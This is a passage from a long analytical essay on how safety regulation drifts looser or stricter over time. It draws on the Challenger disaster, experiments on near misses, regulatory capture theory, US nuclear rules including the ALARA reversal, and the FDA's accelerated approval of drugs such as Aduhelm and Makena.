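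At NASA, officials put the new limits into documents and signed the most important waiver, so an investigator could follow most of the loosening on paper. In Iraq, the written orders stayed just as strict while practice loosened, so anyone who measured stringency from the orders alone would have found no change. A regular review might even have helped there, by forcing someone to notice that the flights no longer followed the order.

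### Experiments on near misses

In a laboratory experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students operate a simulated Mars rover for payoffs that depended on their decisions. All the students saw the same failure data and could look up estimates of wheel damage, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that a near miss lowers the felt risk because people count it as a success.

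Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found the same tendency with flood insurance. Both risk specialists and members of the general public were less likely to buy it after reading about a near miss. The escapes in the study owed a lot to luck, so they were not a good reason to go without insurance next time, although a house that has survived one storm might be sturdier than average.

Near misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people become bolder when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but take more precautions when they see it as one that almost did. The pattern held across several hazards and among people with different levels of expertise.

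Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared three groups facing a hurricane. One had heard about a harmless near miss, one about a near miss with vivid bad news attached, and one about neither. Only the first group took fewer precautions. Its members were more optimistic in general, which helped to explain their choices, but they did not like risk any more than the others did.

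These results suggest one reason why Boisjoly and the senior reviewers reacted so differently to the O-rings. Boisjoly knew that the grease between the rings had come back "jet black", while the senior reviewers had a one-page chart with the words "acceptable risk" on it. Nobody has tested that explanation on NASA's staff, but if it is right, an alarming near miss can seem reassuring to people who only read a summary of it.

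The experiments mostly involve individuals making choices about imaginary hazards, whereas regulators work in groups that include engineers and lawyers. Dillon's *Close encounters* leaves group decisions to future research. The same article describes a field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that found no such relaxation. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 shortly before Hurricane Fran threatened it, and they found no evidence that the false alarm affected whether people evacuated. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, which drew on 298 online respondents, found that some people are generally more inclined than others to read a near miss as a sign of resilience, so a board's reaction may depend partly on who sits on it.

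### Studying only the disasters

Accounts of drift usually start from an accident, and a reader who knows the outcome will see warnings everywhere. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan tried to avoid such hindsight by starting with documents NASA wrote before the accident. Vaughan told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that interviews after such a public event would be "distorted by retrospection".

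Old documents show what people knew at the time, but they don't solve the problem of how researchers choose their cases. According to Vaughan, many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Suppose that NASA accepted 200 such anomalies after similar reviews, and that one of them destroyed a shuttle. Investigators would find that NASA had accepted that anomaly many times. They would find the same history for the other 199 if they looked, so they could learn little from it about which anomalies were dangerous.

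Anyone who studies organisations only after accidents leaves out those that had none. NASA's managers made a similar mistake the night before the Challenger launch, when they looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. Across all flights, the joints between segments had damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, compared with all four at 63°F or below. According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far, but its management then reversed the advice while its engineers still objected. The joint that failed was at about 31°F.

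A second disaster offers some support for Vaughan's theory because it happened after she had published it. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam struck it during launch, a fault that officials had again spent years accepting as normal. Vaughan, who worked with the investigators, found that NASA had made many of the changes recommended after Challenger. However, its safety offices still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding, and budget decisions by the White House and Congress had undermined other reforms. This makes it less likely that Challenger was a fluke, at least within NASA, although researchers noticed this case too because people died.

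### Organisations that stayed careful

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. *The Opposite of Complacent* (Luce, 2019) describes disaster research that began at Berkeley about three decades earlier and involved Karlene Roberts. The Berkeley group studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power company PG&E, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff there treated small faults as signs of larger ones, and junior people could interrupt the work. In a well-known story from the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Officers diverted the planes in the air until the crew found it, and held a ceremony the next day to commend the sailor.

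If these accounts are right, people can stay alert through long quiet periods, and drift is a tendency that good management can resist. But the researchers chose these organisations largely because of their good records, a selection bias opposite to that in studies of disasters. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a series of dangerous close calls involving America's nuclear weapons, which had an excellent safety record too. The organisations in these accounts faced different pressures, since an aircraft carrier has no commercial competitors and PG&E was a regulated monopoly. PG&E also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people, so carefulness in one part of a company doesn't guarantee it in another.

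A better comparison would start with decisions made before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could randomly sample decisions about faults from many firms in one industry, including decisions to stop work. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would judge how strong the evidence was at the time of each decision. If drift is common, researchers should find that firms loosened their standards after quiet periods more often than the evidence justified, and did so most where commercial pressure was greatest.

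Researchers could use luck to separate cause from effect. A firm may have few accidents because it is careful, so they would compare firms with the same fault, where chance gave some an accident and others a near miss. If the lucky firms relaxed their own rules and the unlucky ones tightened theirs, the difference would come from the outcome, since the danger had been the same. Airlines would be good to study because many of them fly the same aircraft under the same regulations while competing on price.

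## Who presses for looser rules, and who presses for stricter ones

Much of the schedule pressure on the shuttle's engineers came from inside NASA. Regulators also face pressure from outside, and the drift argument assumes that most of it comes from firms that want rules that cost less to follow. Economists and political scientists have explained why that should often be true. They have also explained that some regulators grow more cautious over time because officials take the blame for harm they allowed but seldom for delaying a benefit. American nuclear regulation became more cautious for much of its history, until the government set out to reverse the trend in 2025.

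### Why one company can outweigh 40,000 passengers

Suppose the wave limit costs the ferry company £400,000 a year, and the added safety is worth £20 a year to each of 40,000 regular passengers. The limit is then worth £800,000 a year, twice its cost. But the company will readily pay a lawyer £50,000 to argue against it, while no passenger has good reason to give up a day's work to defend £20. Each passenger also benefits if somebody else goes to the hearing, so everyone has a reason to stay at home. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise easily, while large groups whose members each have little at stake usually don't.

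The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the idea to classify policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many.

| | A few pay | Almost everyone pays |
|---|---|---|
| A few benefit | Interest-group politics, such as labour law, where unions and employers fight each other | Client politics, such as rules that kept new airlines out of the market |
| Almost everyone benefits | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety rules | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions |

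Most new safety rules fall in the same category as car safety rules. Wilson thought that such rules need a political entrepreneur, someone who uses a scandal or crisis to rouse an otherwise quiet public, as the campaigner Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. A later proposal to loosen the same rule is client politics, because a few firms gain while the extra risk is spread thinly over everyone else. The public may therefore be watching closely when legislators adopt a rule but have lost interest by the time regulators review it.

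### Stigler's trucks and Peltzman's balance

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire their own regulation and shape it for their own benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers.

One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, Stigler found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer and faced less competition, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted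 for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Regulators who simply wanted to prevent damage would also have set higher limits where the roads were better.

The railways in this example wanted stricter rules for others. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep out new competitors, and a costly safety rule can do that. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how large drug companies cope far better than small ones with the cost of proving that a medicine works, and how the bank rules of 2010 led many small banks to close. Established firms may therefore defend a strict rule that they once opposed.

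People now cite Stigler's article as the source of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". The first objection in a ProMarket critique is that Stigler overclaims. Stigler treated rules that plainly burden an industry as exceptions, yet Congress was then passing a series of laws on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products. A few years later, Congress opened airlines and trucking to competition, which many established firms opposed.

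Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) allowed for such defeats. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains that, in this model, regulators try to maximise their political support, which can come from both producers and consumers. They stop favouring one side when doing so would lose them more support from the other side than it would gain.

Peltzman was writing about prices and profits, but a simple version works for safety. Let s be the strictness of a rule, and let k be how much the public cares about the hazard. Suppose that strictness wins the regulator public support of ks and costs it industry support of s², so that each extra step angers firms more than the last. The regulator's total support is then

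ks − s²

which is highest when s = k/2. If the public loses half its interest during a quiet spell, the regulator halves the strictness of the rule. If an accident doubles public interest, the regulator doubles it. The industry never gets everything it wants while k is above zero, and the actual danger affects the rule only through what the public thinks of it. A regulator like this would loosen in quiet times without ever misreading the log.

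### Information, staff and fees

Industry can also have influence without lobbying or bargaining for votes. A ferry company knows more about its hull than its harbour board does, so the board has to ask the company. The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft, because it lacks the engineers to do it all itself. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, which had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

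Regulators and firms also hire each other's staff. An official who hopes for a job in the industry might go easy on it, or might try to impress future employers by being tough. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the SEC, an American financial regulator, who later joined firms that defend clients against it. On the whole, these lawyers had been tougher than other SEC lawyers, although the study found some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

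The effect of fees on a regulator depends on their terms. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that now cover most of the cost of reviewing new medicines. In return, the agency accepts target dates for its decisions, and it renegotiates the terms with industry every five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but bills applicants by the hour, so it has no financial reason to hurry.

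### Blame, and the drugs that came late

Fear of blame can outweigh all these influences. The families of people killed by a drug the FDA approved can testify before Congress, but most families of people who would have been saved by a drug it delayed never learn that the drug existed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency, said in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised its approvals were too frequent to count.

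Congress had reinforced this caution in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had kept the drug off the American market. The 1962 amendments to the drug law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and ended a system under which a company could start selling a drug if the agency failed to object in time.

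The number of new drugs reaching American patients then fell from about 40 a year to 16, according to *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973). Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole decline and estimated that they cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that many drugs reached Britain years before they reached the United States, a gap that became known as the "drug lag".

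The argument has merit, but Peltzman overstates it. New drugs became rarer in Britain too, so American law can't explain the whole decline. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, since the FDA later judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 older products ineffective. One of Wardell's best-known examples was practolol, a heart drug that he thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Related drugs did prove to save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell was right about the value of this type of drug.

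Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) argues that the FDA's power over companies rests on its standing with doctors, scientists, politicians and patients. A bad approval damages that standing and is hard to take back, so officials have good reason to wait for more data. But waiting also damages the agency's standing if patients are organised enough to complain. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthy patient organisations and heavy press coverage. AIDS activists, who protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988, helped bring about a faster route called accelerated approval.

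Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) warns against inferring an agency's motives from the results of its decisions. Far more desperate patients press for the first drug for a disease than for the fifth, so an agency that responds to patients will approve early entrants faster. This protects established companies from later rivals, which looks like capture even if no company has influenced the agency.

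### Fifty years of tightening at nuclear plants

The NRC opened in 1975, after Congress broke up an older agency that had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. That March, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire, which burned through cables serving the plant's safety systems. The fire harmed no member of the public, but NRC officials, unlike NASA's managers, treated the near miss as a warning and wrote stricter fire rules. They tightened the NRC's rules again after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which released little radiation.

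Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, called the process "regulatory ratcheting", after a wrench that only tightens. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he reported that new requirements in the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. The Cato Institute, a think tank that usually favours less regulation, describes builders having to redo finished work because the standards had changed. It also notes that some of the standards came from experience, such as the Browns Ferry fire, and that nobody knows whether the new rules as a whole were worth their cost.

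Nuclear plants became much more expensive to build, but researchers disagree about how much of the increase to blame on regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. According to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first plant of that design, although experience should have made them cheaper.

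These causes are hard to separate, because a new safety rule can require more supervision and slow the work. Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American policy must be responsible, since costs did not rise like this in several other countries. But policy covers more than safety rules. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in places with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, while coal plants did not. This suggests local opposition raised costs, although the evidence is limited. Opponents of nuclear power had overcome Olson's collective action problem and could turn up at hearings. Utilities had less reason than most firms to fight back, because state regulators usually let them pass their costs on to customers.

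The harm from this caution was hard to see. In 1985, the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants over safety concerns and burned more coal instead. Edson Severnini (2017) found that air pollution rose and birth weights fell in the places most affected, but parents there could not have known that the shutdowns had made their babies smaller.

The same agency could be lenient with plants that were already running. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio and prepared an order to close the plant by the end of the year, but then let it run until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. No utility had ordered a new reactor since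 1978, so hardly any company was pressing for rules that would make new plants cheaper, while the owners of old plants had much to gain from small concessions.

### A rule that could tighten itself

Since 1971, American nuclear regulators have also told plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A worker may receive no more than 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year. Even if its workers receive only half a rem, a plant must consider whether better shielding, shorter shifts or remote tools could reduce their doses further at a reasonable cost.

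The reasoning is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that each extra unit of dose adds the same risk of cancer, however small the total. If that is true, every reduction does some good, and cost is the only reason to stop. In 1975, the NRC set a cutoff for equipment that limits releases from reactors by valuing each rem of dose avoided by one person at $1,000. A filter that cost $100,000 a year and spared the people nearby a combined 50 rem would have failed, because it cost $2,000 per rem.

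ALARA could therefore tighten without any incident, because the reasonable dose falls whenever someone invents a cheaper way to reduce exposure. The NRC now complains that people have applied the principle "without a reasonable stopping point", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Amir Bahadori, a radiation specialist at Kansas State University, supports the principle but agrees that people have consistently misread it.

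Even so, ALARA probably adds little to the cost of nuclear power today. The NRC estimates that replacing it and making the related changes would save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's 95 or so reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. Bahadori told Nuclear News that higher pay for workers worried about their doses could cancel out the savings. New designs might benefit more, because clearer requirements could let their builders work faster, as NRC chairman Ho Nieh argued in McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

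### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up nuclear licensing. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. The agency completed a new licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026, more than a year before its legal deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports. In October it set schedules meant to settle most disputed licensing cases in about a year and the simplest in six months. These schedules mainly change the pace of licensing. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that they left the safety standards for a licence unchanged.

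The radiation proposal of July 2026 goes further. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls it potentially the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991. It would replace ALARA with set precautions that depend on the expected dose. For example, a plant might have to train workers who could receive 0.1 rem a year and monitor each worker who could receive 0.5. Nieh says that the agency is not lowering its safety standard and that the dose limits stay the same. But the text of the proposal does loosen the rules. Nuclear News reports that workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below it. The limit on public exposure from a plant's releases would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. By the NRC's own estimate, that would raise the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 to 9 in 10,000 people.

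New evidence about radiation doesn't explain the change. The NRC rejected petitions to drop ALARA and the linear model in 2021, and it concedes in its 2026 proposal that no agreed alternative to the model is ready for use in regulation. Large continuing studies of radiation workers support a link between dose and some cancers even at low doses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency is weakening protection while confirming the science behind it. A defender could reply that the old rule was stricter than the evidence ever justified, and some of the experts who spoke to Nuclear News liked the idea of precautions that depend on dose. Either way, the president ordered this review openly and said what he wanted from it, so it resembles the declared deregulation of 1992 more than drift.

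Some of the changes will affect later reviews. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*, several NRC rules will expire in January 2027 under "conditional" end dates, and some future rules will last no more than five years. Such a rule will lapse unless officials act in time to keep it, so officials who want it gone can wait. The NRC also now describes its purpose as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society", which makes delay look more like a failure.

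McDermott links the reversal to growing demand for electricity, much of it from AI data centres. For decades, those who stood to gain from more reactors were ordinary customers, who might have saved a little on their bills. Now they include some of the world's richest technology companies and new reactor builders, who can afford to press their case.

### What predicts the direction

A rule is more likely to tighten if people can see the harm and trace it to its source. A nuclear meltdown makes news worldwide, but nobody can identify the extra cancers from a slightly higher radiation dose, so regulators can relax a dose rule with less fear of an outcry. Many harms from AI are also slow to appear. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, describes public pressure as a restraint that arrives late, while lobbying grows with every round of investment. A striking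 event can shorten the delay. Reddy's example is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to exploit software flaws led governments to consider checks before release.

It also matters who can be blamed. The FDA approves individual drugs and the NRC approves individual reactors, so after a disaster everyone knows which agency gave approval. A company that writes and reviews its own safety rule may also be blamed for an accident, but it loses sales with every delay, so the cost of caution is much more visible to it than to a public agency.

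Organised groups can press for looser or stricter rules, depending on what they stand to gain. Patient groups sped up drug approvals and anti-nuclear groups slowed reactor projects, and both had members who cared enough to take part. The people protected by a rule against a rare accident are harder to organise, because nobody knows in advance who the victims would be.

Finally, a regulator can be stricter with firms that can't easily leave. Drug companies put up with the FDA because they can't afford to give up the American market, but the ferry company could move its ship to another harbour. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) shows how the fear of losing a company affected France. In 2022, France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023, it had a promising AI company, Mistral, and joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding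 rules for such models. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the costs of the law could "kill Mistral". The final law still included duties for general-purpose models.

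## Fast approval of medicines in the United States

The FDA's accelerated approval programme, which AIDS activists helped bring about, lets the agency approve a medicine for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company must then study whether it does, and the FDA reviews its decision based on the results. Each approval therefore works like a small adaptive rule. The agency has made more than 340 of these decisions since 1992 and publishes their outcomes, so researchers can count all the cases instead of choosing ones that ended in disaster.

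### From surrogate endpoint to confirmed benefit

Since 1962, companies had needed to prove that a drug worked, which for a fatal disease often meant waiting to see whether fewer of the treated patients died. In 1992, with AIDS killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, the FDA began to accept a surrogate endpoint instead. This is a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, used in place of the benefit patients care about. For HIV, the surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit.

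A drug can improve a surrogate measurement and still harm patients. In the late 1980s, researchers tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and found that patients who took them died more often than those on a placebo. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a white paper from ICER, a nonprofit that assesses the value of medicines, explains that a good surrogate has to do more than correlate with patients' health. It has to predict how their health will change when a treatment changes the measurement.

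After the approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial to check that the expected benefit is real. If it is, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the agency can withdraw it. Under this process, the FDA approved the lung cancer drug Zepzelca in 2020 because tumours had shrunk in about a third of patients in a small trial. The confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival, and the FDA withdrew approval for that use on 30 September 2026, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). The drug is still approved for another use, in combination with a second medicine.

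The programme can loosen in three ways. The FDA can accept weaker evidence for approval, let companies miss the deadline for the confirmatory trial, or leave a drug on sale after the trial fails. Each needs to be tested separately for loosening over time, since the FDA could become stricter about failed trials while accepting weaker evidence for approval.

### What became of the drugs

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, such as one type of cancer, so a single drug can have several accelerated approvals. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer uses for more than five years each after their accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. For 20 of the 46 (43%), a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. For 19 it showed neither, and seven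 had no results yet. The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine gained it without evidence of either benefit.

Many conversions relied on another surrogate. Among 48 conversions in a wider group of cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023, only 19 were based on longer survival. Another 21 were based on how long patients lived before their cancer grew, and seven on tumour shrinkage. The FDA granted the remaining conversion despite a negative trial. The pattern is similar outside cancer. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) describes a study of 50 other products, mostly vaccines and drugs for nerve and blood disorders. Of the 19 that the FDA converted, ten relied on surrogates. Seven of the 19 used the same endpoint that had won them accelerated approval.

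A trial that shows no survival gain doesn't prove the drug is useless, though. Doctors often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which makes the two groups' survival more alike. So 43% is probably an underestimate of the share of these drugs that help, but nobody can say by how much.

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* reports better results. It covers all 344 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2024 and finds that the FDA had converted 189 and withdrawn 45. Of the remaining 110, 87 were less than about five years old, so the group thinks that most trials are on schedule. Friends of Cancer Research is an advocacy organisation that strongly supports the programme, and it treats every conversion as confirmation of benefit. Liu and colleagues count a benefit only if patients live longer or better. Most of the disagreement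 comes from these different definitions of benefit, since the proportions converted are similar.

| Study | Approvals covered | Converted | Withdrawn | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46 cancer uses, 2013–2017 | 29 | 10 | 7 |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 cancer uses, 1992–2022 | 102 | 30 | 34 |
| AJMC | 50 products outside cancer, 2013–2024 | 19 | 3 | 28 |
| Friends of Cancer Research | All 344 uses, 1992–2024 | 189 | 45 | 110 |

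*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides the third set of figures on cancer. The median time from accelerated approval was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Among drugs that gained full approval, those whose confirmatory trial had started before accelerated approval took 2.8 years, against 5.6 for the rest. Drugs took longer if they had shown little benefit at first or carried the FDA's most serious safety warning. Tibau and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors should treat a late trial as a reason for caution. The figures don't prove that starting a trial early leads to faster full approval, because companies may start trials sooner for drugs they believe in.

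It's unclear whether the process has become faster. Liu and colleagues found that the wait for withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the wait for conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. But in an analysis cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the average wait for conversion of cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Recent averages can make the agency look faster than it is if researchers group drugs by year of approval. A drug approved in 2022 can count towards an average calculated in 2024 only if its case ended within two years, so the average leaves out slower cases.

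### The case for approving early

Patients who will die before a trial ends may reasonably prefer an unproven drug to none, and a delay can be as deadly for them as a bad approval. This programme gave patients early access to several HIV drugs and to Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia. Merck credits the programme with making its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner.

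*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access gave people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, about 76,000 more years of life in total, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. About 179,000 of them received cancer drugs early, for 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. The estimates come from a model that had to extend survival curves beyond the trial data.

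Drug companies argue that trials miss some of the drugs' benefit. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports better outcomes in ordinary practice for most of the accelerated drugs studied than for existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. It is also hard in such comparisons to separate a drug's effect from differences between the patients who received it and those who didn't.

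Early approval can be worthwhile even when a drug probably doesn't work. Suppose a drug adds a year of life for each patient if it works, and shortens each patient's life by a tenth of a year through side effects if it doesn't. Approving it early does more good than harm on average if its chance of working is above about 9%. If the drug is useless and 1,000 patients a year take it while a trial runs for three years, they lose 300 years of life between them. If the trial takes 12 years, they lose 1,200. If the drug works, patients gain nothing from the longer trial, because they already have the drug. The reasoning that supports early approval therefore also supports running trials quickly and withdrawing drugs promptly if they fail.

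### Aduhelm

The best-known dispute over entry to fast approval concerns Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019, its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. Once the remaining data were included, patients on the higher dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial still showed no benefit.

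FDA officials worked closely with Biogen on the conflicting results and presented a joint document with the company to the agency's outside advisers in November 2020. An FDA statistician disagreed with the document. Ten of the 11 advisers voted against treating the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain.

Aduhelm also cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain that many scientists think drives the disease. An FDA official had told the advisers that the agency was not using plaque as a surrogate. Senior officials changed course over the following months and granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug reduced plaque. Three of the advisers resigned. Brain scans had shown swelling or bleeding in about four in ten patients on the higher dose, usually without symptoms.

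Regulators normally use a surrogate when direct evidence isn't available yet. For Aduhelm, two large trials had already measured patients' decline, and the advisers had judged the results inadequate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that a congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used the faster programme to get around that judgement. Officials could argue that plaque was a reasonable surrogate, and some evidence supports them. Companies took eight plaque-clearing antibodies to large trials, and two others, Leqembi and Kisunla, showed signs of slowing decline. But most of this evidence came after the FDA's decision, so it can't justify that decision under the test for drift.

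The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. Medicare limited the drug's use more than the FDA had, by paying for it only under a policy that required further evidence. This kept sales very low, and Biogen abandoned both the drug and the trial in 2024.

### Makena

Makena's approval was less controversial, but problems arose later, when its confirmatory trial failed. The drug was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those who received it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA accepted a reduction in early births as a surrogate for healthier babies, but waited until a confirmatory trial had begun before approving the drug in February 2011.

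That trial took until 2019. Many American women didn't want to risk getting a placebo when they could have the drug itself, so most participants came from other countries, especially Russia and Ukraine. Among about 1,700 women, roughly 11% in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies' health was no better with Makena.

The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 that October to recommend withdrawing Makena. Its supporters argued that the women in the new trial had been at lower risk than those in the first, and that American women at high risk, many of them Black, had no other treatment. The agency proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company contested it. A second panel voted 14 to 1 against the drug in October 2022, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. By then, Makena had been on sale for 12 years, including four after the failed trial.

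The close vote suggests that an adviser in 2019 could reasonably have wanted another trial. It's harder to defend a procedure that took 30 months from the FDA's proposal to its final decision while doctors went on prescribing the drug. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three cases in which a company has contested a proposed withdrawal. The FDA took 11 months to remove Avastin's approval for breast cancer.

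### The 2022 law and the "underway" rule

In December 2022, Congress responded to Aduhelm and the late trials by passing the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The act lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval, makes companies report on their trials' progress every 180 days rather than every year, and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The maker of the blood cancer drug Pepaxto was the first company to contest a withdrawal under the new procedure, and it lost within seven months.

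The text leaves a lot to officials' judgement. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that the FDA may require an early trial only "as appropriate". *Accelerated approval*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation, describes the agency's December 2024 proposal to set the terms of the trial by the date of approval and to refuse accelerated approval if a proper trial wasn't feasible. A month later, the agency said that to count as "underway", a trial should have a realistic completion date, show progress towards it and have started enrolling patients. The agency "generally intends" to insist on this, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). But in May 2026 the FDA's page for the guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for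 Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), still marked it as a draft with "non-binding recommendations".

The FDA soon made its first big exception to the rule. In September 2025, it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 Americans. The agency had previously turned the drug down, and the company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that comes with approval. The FDA therefore approved the drug first and required the company to start enrolling patients in early 2026. With so few patients and so little money, the company might never have run the trial or brought the drug to market if the FDA had insisted on the rule.

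### Changes to the evidence standard in 2025 and 2026

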